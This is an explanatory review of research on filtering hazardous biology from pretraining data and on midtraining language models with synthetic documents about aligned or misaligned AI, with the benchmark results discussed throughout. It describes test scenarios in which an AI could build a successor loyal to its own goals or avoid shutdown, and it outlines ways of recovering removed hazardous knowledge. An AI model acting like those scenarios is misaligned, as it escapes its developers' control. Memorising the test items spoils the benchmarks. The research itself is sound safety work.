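Biologists wrote the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio, which cover subjects such as virology and methods for altering viral genomes. The benchmark measures factual recall, which is only a small part of what someone would need to cause harm.

A model can also do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. When they gave three other language models only the answer options, the models picked the right one 50 to 55% of the time. All three were right on the same 405 questions. Removing those leaves a robust subset of 868 questions, which is the multiple-choice test in the grid.

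Models can still guess some answers in the robust subset. With the 405 questions subtracted from each model's total, the three models still got 27 to 34% of the remaining questions right without reading them. The filtered models scored 34 to 37% when they could read the questions. Much of their margin over chance (25%) could be skilled guessing, so the filters may have removed more knowledge than this test suggests.

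The guessable questions can also distort a comparison between filters. On the full benchmark, the model with a blocklist-filtered anneal scored 39.91%, and the one with a two-stage anneal from the same checkpoint scored 41.16%. The two-stage model's advantage came entirely from the 405 guessable questions, where it led by nearly eight points. It was slightly behind on the rest, so its higher overall score is not good evidence that its weaker filter let hazardous knowledge through. Perhaps the extra science in its anneal made it better at recognising a plausible answer.

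The cloze version makes guessing harder because the model never receives the answer options together. The evaluation program computes the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusts for length and picks the most probable. The cloze version excludes 197 questions that only make sense with the options in view, leaving 1,076. The filtered models scored 24 to 27%, roughly chance. This is encouraging for the filters as a safeguard, but it makes the test nearly useless for comparing them because a score at chance can't fall further.

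The baseline's scores were also low, which limited how far filtering could reduce them. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the baseline passed 50% on the full benchmark, where Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with far more training, scores 72%. On the cloze questions, the baseline scored 36% and Llama 46%. A better-trained model would have more knowledge to remove, so a removal experiment on it could detect smaller differences between filters.

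*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), a paper on removing knowledge from finished models, uses a more strictly selected "high-quality subset" of 144 biology questions. Better questions help, but with so few, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about eight points, nearly as large as the whole effect of filtering in the grid.

O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models scored lower because they had had less practice with multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned the unfiltered baseline and the model with the two-stage anneal on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, screened with their blocklist. Each model gained about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them barely changed, from 9.7 points to 9.8. Lack of practice therefore doesn't explain the gap. Both models had probably already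 had enough practice from FLAN, which made up 17% of the anneal.

### Absent or hidden knowledge

A model can score low because it lacks the knowledge or because it has the knowledge but fails to use it. The distinction matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. It would also matter for the missing run with unfiltered pretraining and a filtered anneal. If that model scored 33%, it might have forgotten some biology, or its last 50 billion tokens might just have made biological answers less likely.

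The usual test is to fine-tune the model and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for two passes over the WMDP collection of threat-related papers, or 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. They compared the filtered models with unfiltered models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning better.

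Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, is a gentler test and easier to interpret. Threat-related papers can teach a model facts it never had, so a higher score after training on them doesn't prove that it already had the knowledge. General encyclopedia text teaches almost none of the answers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working under this training, which means the knowledge had only been hidden. The filtered models' scores didn't improve. WikiText would be the best first test for the missing run, with the fully filtered model as a comparison.

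Another of their attacks altered the models' internal activations while they answered. This raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on cloze ones. The team suspects the attack taught the models general tricks for choosing between options. That seems likely, since recovering the facts should have raised both scores.

The amount of text needed to retrain a filtered model depends on what counts as recovery, and it can be far less than 305 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus, measured in tokens, and pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters on the rest. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted held-out papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens.

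Most of the difference probably comes from the measure. A model can quickly learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which lowers its prediction error, without learning the facts it needs to answer questions. Scores on medical questions and prediction error on papers also gave very different impressions in Marin's medical anneal. A removal experiment should therefore report relearning curves for both measures. The two projects also covered different subjects and used different model sizes, so their results don't really contradict each other.

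Glarou and Jaggi also tried a more aggressive method. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. In their smaller models, they started these steps at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%, keeping the number of steps the same. The later they started, the harder the knowledge was to restore, although at 521 million parameters an early start did less damage to other abilities. They didn't test a start as late as the anneal, but a branched experiment could do so with little compute.

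Relearning tests can mislead in both directions. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that slow relearning alone doesn't prove that knowledge is absent, because relearning speed depends partly on how a model's weights are scaled, even when its answers are identical. Fast relearning can also reflect the repair of general damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model whose general accuracy was only 26% after an unlearning method damaged it. Fine-tuning on hazardous text raised its hazard score by 17 points, but also raised its general accuracy to 55%. The fine-tuning had partly repaired the model, and a test of hazardous knowledge alone would have made this look like the return of hidden facts.

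A model can also be harmful without having learned hazardous facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The models could still read and use facts that filtering had removed from their training data, so a filtered model with a search tool could look those facts up.

### Anneals on false biology

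O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information instead of only withholding the true information. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the threat-related papers in two ways. One version changed the names, numbers and technical terms so that the text was wrong but would seem plausible to a non-expert. The other kept each paper's subject but added irrelevant high-school cell biology until the text was close to nonsense. They mixed these documents into the anneals of models trained on blocklist-filtered data, hoping that false beliefs would make the true facts harder to learn later.

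The models did learn slightly more slowly from threat-related papers, at least on the multiple-choice test. In the other evaluations, the false documents raised hazard scores more often than they lowered them. Reading false biology shouldn't make a model better at biology, so the researchers suspect that the models became more familiar with biological language and used that to guess.

The models may also have learned some true biology from the documents. For the plausible version, Claude was instructed to leave common knowledge unchanged and alter only material at college level or above. The blocklist had removed a lot of harmless biology along with the hazardous text, so a model annealed on the filtered data could have benefited from whatever remained correct in the rewritten papers.

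The false claims were also unlikely to be consistent with one another, because Claude rewrote each passage separately and could give the same virus different false properties in different papers. Training on many incompatible claims may teach a model only that the subject is confusing. The researchers think this is one reason they failed to implant false beliefs, although an earlier project at Anthropic had succeeded on a smaller scale.

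Two extra arms would help explain the failure. One would train on harmless biology papers that Claude had rewritten without introducing errors. If this raised the hazard score just as much, the likely cause would be biological language rather than the falsehoods. The other would train on the false documents starting from the unfiltered checkpoint, to test whether they displace facts the model has already learned. The models in the original experiment had learned few such facts. The team could also write questions whose wrong options match particular false claims, and count how often the models choose them. Without such questions, a model that has learned the false claims looks the same as one that is guessing.

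### What developers report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls filtering an effective mitigation against some undesired capabilities, but warns that it is difficult in practice because web text comes in many languages and whether a document is harmful depends on its context. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged whether the filtering worked.

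Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are active for each token. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers filtered harmful content and personal data from its pretraining corpus. The report describes no experiment that measured how the filtering affected the model.

Reflection clearly had the means to run a controlled experiment on a safety filter. It tested every change to its pretraining recipe, including changes to the data mix, on a series of models from about 300 million to 6 billion parameters. It accepted a change only if it reliably saved compute without harming stability or benchmark scores. A safety filter could go through the same tests with a measure of hazardous knowledge added, although the smallest models would probably know too little for their results to mean much. Other developers may have run such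 tests, and one report is not enough to judge the industry.

The Deep Ignorance results may also not apply to every kind of harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents. Filtering may do much less about tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, which require no specialised knowledge. The same doubt applies to filtering text about AI, where the aim is to change how the model behaves.

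## Adding alignment documents in the anneal

A developer who wants a model to behave well as an AI assistant can filter out text about AI behaving badly and add text about AI behaving well. Tice and colleagues tried both, and the additions they made late in training are the closest published match to a branched safety anneal.

They were worried about what they call self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model trained on many stories of AI systems deceiving people or seizing power behaves the same way.

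Their late-stage arms start from the 6.9-billion-parameter checkpoint of O'Brien and colleagues, which had trained on 500 billion tokens of unfiltered web text. The control arm trains on another 50 billion tokens, made up of 25 billion from long web documents, 24 billion from a curated web collection and 1 billion of multiple-choice questions. Two treated arms get the same text plus about 500 million tokens each of synthetic documents about AI systems. In one arm's documents the systems act as their developers would wish, and in the other's they don't. In every arm the learning rate rises to 2.25 × 10⁻⁴ and then falls to zero along a cosine.

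### The questions and the documents

The researchers first created the test questions by giving texts on AI safety to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and asking it to write questions about the risks in each. Claude wrote 2,671 "Articles" questions from 135 blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts, plus *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. It wrote 1,503 "Textbook" questions from the ten chapters of an introduction to AI safety.

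Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one example, the model has to design its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or make one that appears to meet the specification but is loyal to the current model's goals. The misaligned option usually brings something useful for almost any goal, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned option, so random answers give 50%.

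The right answers are easy to spot. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. This confirms that the options are labeled correctly, but it also shows that a capable model can give either set of answers on request. A low rate is therefore better evidence of the persona a model has adopted than of what it would do in a difficult situation.

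Several language models then wrote thousands of documents for each Articles question. In each document, an AI in a similar situation takes one of the two actions, and the text explains why it avoided the other. The full collection has nearly 15 million documents and 11 billion tokens, of which the anneal used 500 million tokens. If the sample was spread evenly, it contained roughly 250 documents for each Articles question, so the model had read the answer to each question many times in some form. The researchers made no documents for the Textbook questions, so these test whether the effect extends to situations the documents don't cover.

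Generating a billion tokens cost about $500. At that price, the text for one arm costs $250, far less than the anneal itself.

### The effect on the base models

The table shows the misalignment rates of the base models, including those trained on the 500 million synthetic tokens in the extra billion-token stage after the anneal.

| Synthetic documents | Stage | Articles questions | Textbook questions |
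|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Aligned AI | Anneal | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Misaligned AI | Anneal | 67.2% | 59.8% |
| Aligned AI | Extra stage | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Misaligned AI | Extra stage | 73.5% | 67.9% |

Adding the alignment documents in the anneal lowered the rate by 39 points on the Articles questions and by 35 points on the Textbook questions, so the model did more than memorise answers. But the Textbook questions are a fairly easy test of generalisation, because Claude wrote both sets in the same format and about the same kinds of risk.

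The alignment and misalignment documents come from the same process and cover the same situations. They differ mainly in what the AI chooses to do, so neither the style of synthetic text nor the extra tokens can explain the 61-point gap between the two arms. Seed noise is also very unlikely to explain it, even though each arm was run only once.

A second branch point gives a similar result. The researchers used a list of keywords to remove most text about AI from both pretraining and the anneal. The resulting model had a rate of 30.9% on the Articles questions, and adding the alignment documents to this filtered anneal lowered the rate to 2.3%. The reduction is smaller than from the unfiltered checkpoint, but the filtered model also had less room to improve.

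The extra stage had a larger effect than the anneal, although both used 500 million synthetic tokens. Both stages lower the learning rate from the same peak to zero, so AdamW's coefficients give those tokens about the same total weight in each and don't explain the difference. In the extra stage, the documents made up half of every batch instead of 1%, and the model trained on far less other text alongside and after them. The documents' share of the mix may therefore affect behavior, as well as the number of tokens. An arm with 500 million synthetic tokens in an anneal of 5 billion would help to show how the effect depends on the share.

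The researchers also tested checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps during the anneal. The rates got close to their final values fairly early, which they take to suggest that far fewer documents might be enough. This is hard to conclude from the checkpoints alone, because the first 2,000 steps use only about 84 million tokens of the documents but account for about a third of the anneal's learning rate summed over all steps. The model is also learning to answer multiple-choice questions during these steps, so part of the early change may come from learning the format. A full anneal with a fifth of the documents would test the claim directly.

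### Three kinds of document

In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues tried two kinds of fiction. One set contained 5,219 versions of out-of-copyright stories with a kind AI written into them. Huckleberry Finn, for example, gains a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The other set contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous character who followed a list of principles and whose name was a reserved symbol. All the models in this comparison were trained on data with the AI text filtered out.

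On the misalignment questions, both sets of stories did much worse than the documents about specific situations. The misalignment rate fell when the prompt told the model it was the character from the second set, but the researchers measured this drop against the unfiltered model. Filtering alone lowers the rate from 45% to 31%, so the filtered model would be a fairer comparison.

The researchers suggest that the situation documents did best because they resemble the test and consist almost entirely of AI behavior, while the stories are mostly plot and setting. The stories' length may have made this worse. The first set has 881 million tokens, and its stories average about 169,000 tokens each, ten times the model's context window. The model would have trained on many passages in which the AI does nothing important.

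The second set was also smaller, at only 346 million tokens. A team could separate the effect of fiction from the effect of resembling the test by writing short stories about the same high-stakes situations and matching the number of tokens.

### After post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training. They fine-tuned each one on 2.15 million conversations, for about 4 billion tokens in two passes. They then applied direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The table gives the misalignment rates on the Articles questions under three system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation.

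| Synthetic documents | No system prompt | "You are an AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Aligned AI, anneal | 24.2% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
| Misaligned AI, anneal | 44.6% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
| Aligned AI, extra stage | 15.2% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned AI, extra stage | 45.7% | 47.5% | 42.6% |

The prompts for the base models all described the model as an AI, so the middle column is the closest comparison. With that prompt, the benefit of the alignment documents in the anneal fell from 39 points to 21. Without a system prompt, it fell to 11. Researchers who report how much of the effect survived therefore have to specify which prompt they used.

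The misalignment documents lost more of their effect. They raised the rate by 22 points in the base model, but after post-training the increase was 6 points with the middle prompt and 2.5 on the Textbook questions. With one run per arm, differences this small could be noise.

Post-training also made the model with the alignment documents worse, raising its rate from 6% to 20%. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch in subject, since their documents cover deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in post-training mostly teach models to handle dangerous or toxic requests. A simpler explanation is that billions of tokens on other subjects weakened whatever each model had learned from its documents. That would also explain why the gap between the two treated models shrank from 61 percentage points to 27.

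The alignment documents might also add little to a model with stronger training. With the middle prompt, Ai2's finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models scored 13.0% and 13.6%, both better than the model annealed on the documents. They are also far more capable, scoring 79% and 86% on GSM8K compared with 35% for the control arm. Repeating the anneal from an OLMo checkpoint would test whether the documents still help.

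After post-training, fine-tuning on another 729 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code left misalignment rates roughly unchanged. But in these tests, fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice made all four main models broadly misaligned, including one trained on alignment documents throughout pretraining.

The researchers also measured general abilities after post-training. The table shows the average of seven benchmarks and the results for the two with the largest losses, MMLU and PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning).

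| Checkpoint and anneal data | Synthetic documents in the anneal | MMLU | PIQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 53% | 66% | 49% |
| Unfiltered | Aligned AI | 47% | 58% | 47% |
| Unfiltered | Misaligned AI | 53% | 58% | 48% |
| Filtered | None | 53% | 65% | 48% |
| Filtered | Aligned AI | 52% | 69% | 48% |

A six-point loss is large for MMLU, although Tice and colleagues describe the scores as largely consistent. When the anneal started from the filtered checkpoint, the same kind of documents lowered MMLU by only one point and raised PIQA by four. Either the documents' effect depends on the rest of the data, or these scores vary by several points between runs. The evidence is too weak to show that the documents damage general abilities or to rule it out.

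### Fine-tuning examples that contradict the documents

Post-training data for a real assistant contains mistakes, and some examples will reward the behavior that the alignment documents discourage. Baines and colleagues studied how much of this data the documents' effect can withstand. They started from finished base models, varied the dose from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, and nearly always gave the control as many tokens as the treated arm. They mixed the synthetic documents with an equal amount of ordinary text.

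The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter. A crew qualifies if it has enough skill, has done fewer than three voyages that week and holds any specialty the voyage needs. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules settle ties. Another set describes clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The control arm trains only on ordinary text.

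After brief general instruction tuning, every model trains on 8,192 example assignments. These are ambiguous because the charter and the profit motive lead to the same crew. The researchers then test the models on voyages where the two motives lead to different crews, so a model's choices show which motive it learned from the examples.

After training on 190 million tokens with the charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter in 90% of the test cases, compared with 37% for its control. With the profit documents, the model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents largely determined how the model generalized from identical fine-tuning data.

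The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones where the clerk ignores the charter and takes the cheapest crew. The table shows how often each model followed the charter in the test.

| Model | Midtraining tokens | Charter documents, ambiguous examples | Control, ambiguous examples | Charter documents, 2% profit examples | Control, 2% profit examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65% | 22% | 9% | 8% |
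| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75% | 43% | 5% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90% | 37% | 13% | 5% |

With the 2% of profit examples, the charter documents made almost no difference. Adding more documents hardly helped, and after a billion tokens of midtraining, GLM-4.5-Air still followed the charter in only 17% of cases.

The 2% share makes this weakness look more severe than it is. The other 98% of the examples fit both motives equally well, so the 164 replacements were the only evidence in the fine-tuning data about which motive to follow, and they all favored profit. A developer might want a model to learn from such consistent examples. The result is more worrying when the examples are mistakes, because a model has no obvious way to distinguish a mistake from a deliberate correction.

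In a more balanced test, the team made 10% of the examples favor the charter and 10% favor profit, leaving 80% ambiguous. If the documents had given the model a firm motive, they should have decided which side it favored, but most of their effect disappeared here too.

Midtraining on the profit documents kept more of its effect. When 2% of the examples favored the charter, the GLM-4.5-Air model trained on those documents followed the charter in 38% of cases, compared with 77% for the control. A good part of the effect therefore remained, but the team did not find similar resistance in any other model.

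Asking a model about its motives doesn't reveal the change. The GLM-4.5-Air model with purely ambiguous examples and the one with 2% profit examples knew the charter about equally well and expressed similar support for following rules over making money. Their behavior differed only when they had to assign crews, where the first followed the charter 90% of the time and the second 13%. The second model was also more sensitive to price, and followed the charter less often as the crew the charter favored became more expensive.

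The Tice questions are closer to those conversations than to the assignment task, since each describes a choice and the model answers with a letter. A model might keep giving aligned answers to them even after post-training had changed how it behaves when it carries out tasks.

### Rules that the fine-tuning never shows

A developer can't demonstrate good behavior in every situation, so a major hope for alignment documents is that they will improve behavior in situations post-training leaves out. To test this, Baines and colleagues used documents that covered all seven of the charter's rules. The fine-tuning examples always followed the charter but were designed so that two of the rules never decided an assignment.

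Models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On the two rules that were not demonstrated, the charter documents raised compliance over the controls, from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B. Even with the documents, both models broke these rules too often to be reliable.

Some of the gain came from worked examples inside the documents. About half of the documents include a case worked through to a decision, such as a memo that compares four crews and identifies the right one. When the team replaced the worked examples for the two untested rules with descriptions of the same rules, the gain shrank in both models.

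The team also removed every worked example from the documents for Gemma 3 12B and repeated the ambiguous fine-tuning. The model then followed the charter in 37% of conflicts, down from 65% with the worked examples but above the control's 22%. Descriptions alone produced about a third of the original effect.

This matters for the Tice documents, because almost all of them show an AI facing a particular choice and making it. Their success is weaker evidence about documents that state a principle without showing it in action. An anneal with two arms, one for demonstrations and one for descriptions, would compare the effects of the two kinds of document.

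A second invented subject, a programming language called "Python 4" with odd rules, gave a more surprising result. The team wrote documents about the language, then fine-tuned models on programs that use four of its rules but not another four. In GLM-4.5-Air, 1,024 fine-tuning examples raised use of the demonstrated rules from 76% to 91% but lowered use of the other four from 75% to 50%. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, use of the other four fell from 48% to 9%.

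The fine-tuning seems to have suppressed the rules that its examples didn't show, perhaps because the models learned from those examples that Python 4 programs work without those rules. If alignment works the same way, a post-training set that covers only harmful requests could weaken what the models learned about deception from the documents. That would fit the rise in misalignment that Tice and colleagues saw.

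### Reinforcement learning

All the results so far come from training on example answers or pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model produce its own answers and rewards the good ones. For this test, Baines and colleagues trained the Gemma 4 26B-A4B base model on the charter documents, then added the resulting change in its weights to Google's finished assistant version of the model.

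Without written reasoning, the results depended heavily on the training method. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the charter model followed the charter more often than the control. The paper's text gives a difference of 34 points, but its full results table implies 20. After reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments, the difference was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheaper crew.

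When the model reasoned before answering, the charter documents had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning, and the effect shrank slightly over 256 steps. The model still had the information from the documents but often didn't act on it. In its reasoning, it sometimes quoted phrases that appeared only in the documents and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

The control in this experiment trained on 50 million tokens and the charter model on 190 million, so the comparison is less clean than the others. Each model was also trained only once. The results are a reason to include reinforcement learning in future tests, but they can't show how much of an alignment effect it usually removes.

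With Python 4, reinforcement learning was less harmful. As training went on, a reasoning version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model increased its use of the undemonstrated rules to about 20% and of the demonstrated ones to above 70%. Both rates started very low, so they could not have fallen much.

### Model Spec midtraining and related work

The strongest positive evidence comes from Li and colleagues (2026), who proposed Model Spec midtraining. A model spec is a developer's written account of how a model should behave. The method trains a model on documents about the spec, then fine-tunes it on examples of the behavior. The documents are meant to shape what the model learns from the examples.

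Baines and colleagues evaluated the models that Li and colleagues released, using tests in which a model acts as an agent and can take harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct started with a misalignment score of 0.67. Fine-tuning on good examples lowered it to 0.48, and combining the examples with the spec documents lowered it to 0.03. In Qwen3-32B, the examples alone lowered the score from 0.51 to 0.14, and adding the documents lowered it only to 0.11.

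The first result is impressive, and these tests involve more realistic behavior than the two-option questions. The documents also gave some protection from bad examples. Baines and colleagues rebuilt the training for Qwen2.5 and replaced 2% of the good examples with bad ones, which gave a score of 0.31 with the documents and 0.65 without them. With 20% bad examples, the score with the documents rose to 0.67.

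The documents held up better here than in the charter experiment, probably because the remaining 98% of the examples supported them, rather than supporting neither side. Alignment documents may therefore be most useful when post-training is mostly consistent with them.

Baines and colleagues also used six models to try to reproduce another of Li and colleagues' experiments. The fine-tuning examples express a liking for cream cheese, and the documents connect this liking to either affordability or America. If the training works as intended, a model will then favor affordable or American things more generally.

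A model might do so simply because it has read a lot of text praising America, whatever the fine-tuning contained. Let T(d, f) be the strength of the preference, where d is 1 if the model read the documents and f is 1 if it trained on the cream cheese examples. The documents change what the model learns from the examples only if

[T(1, 1) − T(0, 1)] − [T(1, 0) − T(0, 0)] > 0

Each comparison takes the effect of the documents in models that trained on the examples and subtracts their effect in models that didn't. Six models and two kinds of documents give twelve comparisons. The difference was clearly positive in six, marginal in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. The method sometimes works as intended, but not reliably in this setting.

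Anthropic and OpenAI have reported different results. According to Baines and colleagues' summary, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) found that documents about the company's constitution for its models improved behavior in unfamiliar agentic tests, and that the gains could persist through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How Far Does Alignment Midtraining Generalize?* (Korbak and colleagues, 2026) found that the effects of its documents tended to disappear during training for reasoning, and that the documents brought no clear gains on more realistic tests. The models, documents and post-training all differed, so the two results needn't conflict, but a developer can't assume that documents which helped one laboratory will help another.

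*Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho et al., 2026) falls between the two. According to the same summary, it reports gains in several settings but weaker gains when a model had to resist pressure after fine-tuning.

A small study on a different value found a large but short-lived effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that link helpful, honest and harmless AI to concern for animals. The model scored 77% on 26 open-ended questions about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. The advantage disappeared after both models trained on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. The paper also lists as a contribution that the effect survives conventional fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

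The initial advantage is also hard to interpret. The first model trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens, about 27 times as many as the second model's 0.19 million. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, so it may have favored its own phrasing or arguments.

The effect Tice and colleagues found partly survived fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens, while the effect in the animal study didn't survive fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. Tice and colleagues trained on a hundred times as many synthetic tokens and updated all the model weights, whereas the animal study trained only a small set of added weights. Either difference could explain why one effect lasted longer. Running the anneal with several different amounts of synthetic data, followed by the same post-training each time, would show whether more data makes the effect last longer.

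### Testing the finished assistants

Every arm of an alignment anneal needs post-training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned on 4 billion tokens, 8% as many as in their 50-billion-token anneal, and their preference stage took only five hours on six processors. Stopping at the base model would save little compute and leave out the post-trained results, which developers care about most.

The scores from before post-training are still worth reporting. If the documents changed the base model but not the assistant, post-training removed or hid the effect. If neither changed, the experiment gives little information about post-training.

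A small change in the fine-tuning data can decide the outcome, so each arm should go through both a standard recipe and a version with a few percent of contradictory examples. This includes the control arm, since the contradictory examples change its behavior too. Baines and colleagues used between 2 and 10 million tokens for this kind of fine-tuning, which is negligible next to an anneal. Reinforcement learning takes more work, but a team that intends to use it on the real assistant has to test it. The team also needs versions of both arms without aligned examples, to find out whether the documents change what a model learns from those examples.

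The tests should cover some behavior that appears in neither the fine-tuning examples nor the worked cases in the documents. They should also include tasks in which the model has to act, preferably ones where doing the right thing requires a growing sacrifice. Questions about what an AI ought to do can stay in the set, mainly to show whether a model that behaves badly can still give the right answer.

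Post-training also affects how many repeats the experiment needs. If it halves the effect and the noise stays the same, the team needs four times as many seeds per arm. Post-training adds its own noise too. Some repeats should be new anneals, each with its own post-training, because post-training one annealed model several times doesn't measure how much the anneals differ.

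## Whether the result holds when the data is present throughout pretraining

Tice and colleagues also trained models with their synthetic documents present throughout pretraining, so we can check how well the anneal effect predicts the full-run effect.

For the throughout arm, they pretrained a model from scratch with about 5 billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AI mixed into the web text, then added another 500 million in the anneal. The documents made up about 1% of each stage. The two late arms each got only 500 million tokens of these documents, one in the anneal and the other in the extra billion-token stage after it. The table gives the misalignment rates on the Articles questions.

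| Aligned-AI documents | Synthetic tokens | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, "You are an AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% |
| Anneal only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 20.2% |
| Extra stage only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 14.4% |

In the base models, documents seen later in training had a larger effect, even though the throughout arm trained on eleven times as many. Post-training changed the order of the arms. With the "AI assistant" prompt, the throughout arm's rate rose by only 3 points while the rates of both late arms rose by about 14, leaving the throughout arm with the lowest rate.

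The post-trained throughout arm's lead over the extra stage is too small to mean much, at 2 points without a system prompt and 0.1 points with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. Its lead over the anneal arm is more consistent, with a lower rate on both question sets, under all four system prompts, and with or without filtering of the other AI text. These 16 comparisons involve only two pairs of trained models, so they are weaker evidence than 16 independent comparisons would be.

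Tice and colleagues conclude that adding documents only in the anneal captures most of the benefit of adding them throughout pretraining. After post-training, the anneal-only arm achieved 73% of the reduction seen in the throughout-pretraining arm with the "AI assistant" prompt, but 49% with no system prompt. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites the same work for a more pessimistic view, that the effect of adding documents late may be a lower bound on their effect when added throughout pretraining. The results from the post-trained models support that reading, but those from the base models contradict it.

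The throughout arm also did worse on general abilities, averaging 45% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 47% for both late arms and 49% for the control. Its largest losses were 11 points each on PIQA and ARC-Easy, a test of school science. When the researchers filtered out the other AI text, the throughout arm kept its scores on those two tests but lost 11 points on GSM8K. Because the losses moved from one test to another, they look more like luck than an effect of the documents. The throughout arms had their own pretraining runs, with the data in a different order, so this luck doesn't cancel out as it does when comparing anneals from one checkpoint.

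### Separating dose from timing

The throughout arm used the same synthetic mix in its anneal as the anneal arm, so comparing the two measures the effect of adding 5 billion earlier tokens. On the Articles questions, these tokens raised the base model's misalignment rate by 3 points and lowered the post-trained model's rate by 4.5 to 11 points, depending on the prompt. They may have lowered the post-trained rate because they came early or because there were so many of them.

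An anneal with 5.5 billion synthetic tokens would match the throughout arm's dose. The text already exists, so this would require only one more anneal. If the model did as well after post-training as the throughout arm, the number of documents would probably explain that arm's lead. If it still did worse, early exposure would look more important.

Even this comparison would change the documents' share of the data, which would be about 10% of the anneal instead of 1%. The share equals the dose divided by the length of the stage, so an experimenter who compares a short stage with a long one can hold the dose or the share constant, but not both.

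Moving a window of fixed length avoids this problem. The experimenter could mix 500 million synthetic tokens into a 50-billion-token stretch at the start, middle, or end of training. The end version is the existing anneal arm. The start version needs a full run of 550 billion tokens, and the middle version needs 300 billion more from a saved checkpoint. At the prices Tice and colleagues assumed, these two runs would cost about $54,000 in total. The learning rate would still differ between the windows, but a developer who moves real data earlier or later also changes the learning rate at which the model trains on it.

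An arm requiring less compute would start from the throughout model's checkpoint just before its anneal and anneal it on text without the documents. The researchers evaluated that checkpoint, so it already exists. This arm would measure how much of the early documents' effect survives 50 billion tokens of other text. If nearly all of it survived, the late documents in the throughout arm would be largely unnecessary.

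### When the sign changes

The documents about misaligned AI give a more troubling result. The table shows misalignment rates on both question sets. The rates for the post-trained models are from runs with the "AI assistant" prompt.

| Misaligned-AI documents | Articles, base | Articles, post-trained | Textbook, base | Textbook, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
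| Throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 40.1% | 19.1% |
| Anneal only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 59.8% | 41.3% |
| Extra stage only | 73.5% | 47.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |

Adding the documents late made the post-trained models slightly worse than the control, but including them throughout pretraining made the post-trained model much better, by 14 points on the Articles questions and 20 on the Textbook questions. The other three system prompts show the same pattern, with the throughout model 8 to 21 points better than the control. A developer who ran only the anneal would correctly conclude that adding such documents late does some harm, but would be wrong to assume that including them throughout pretraining does too.

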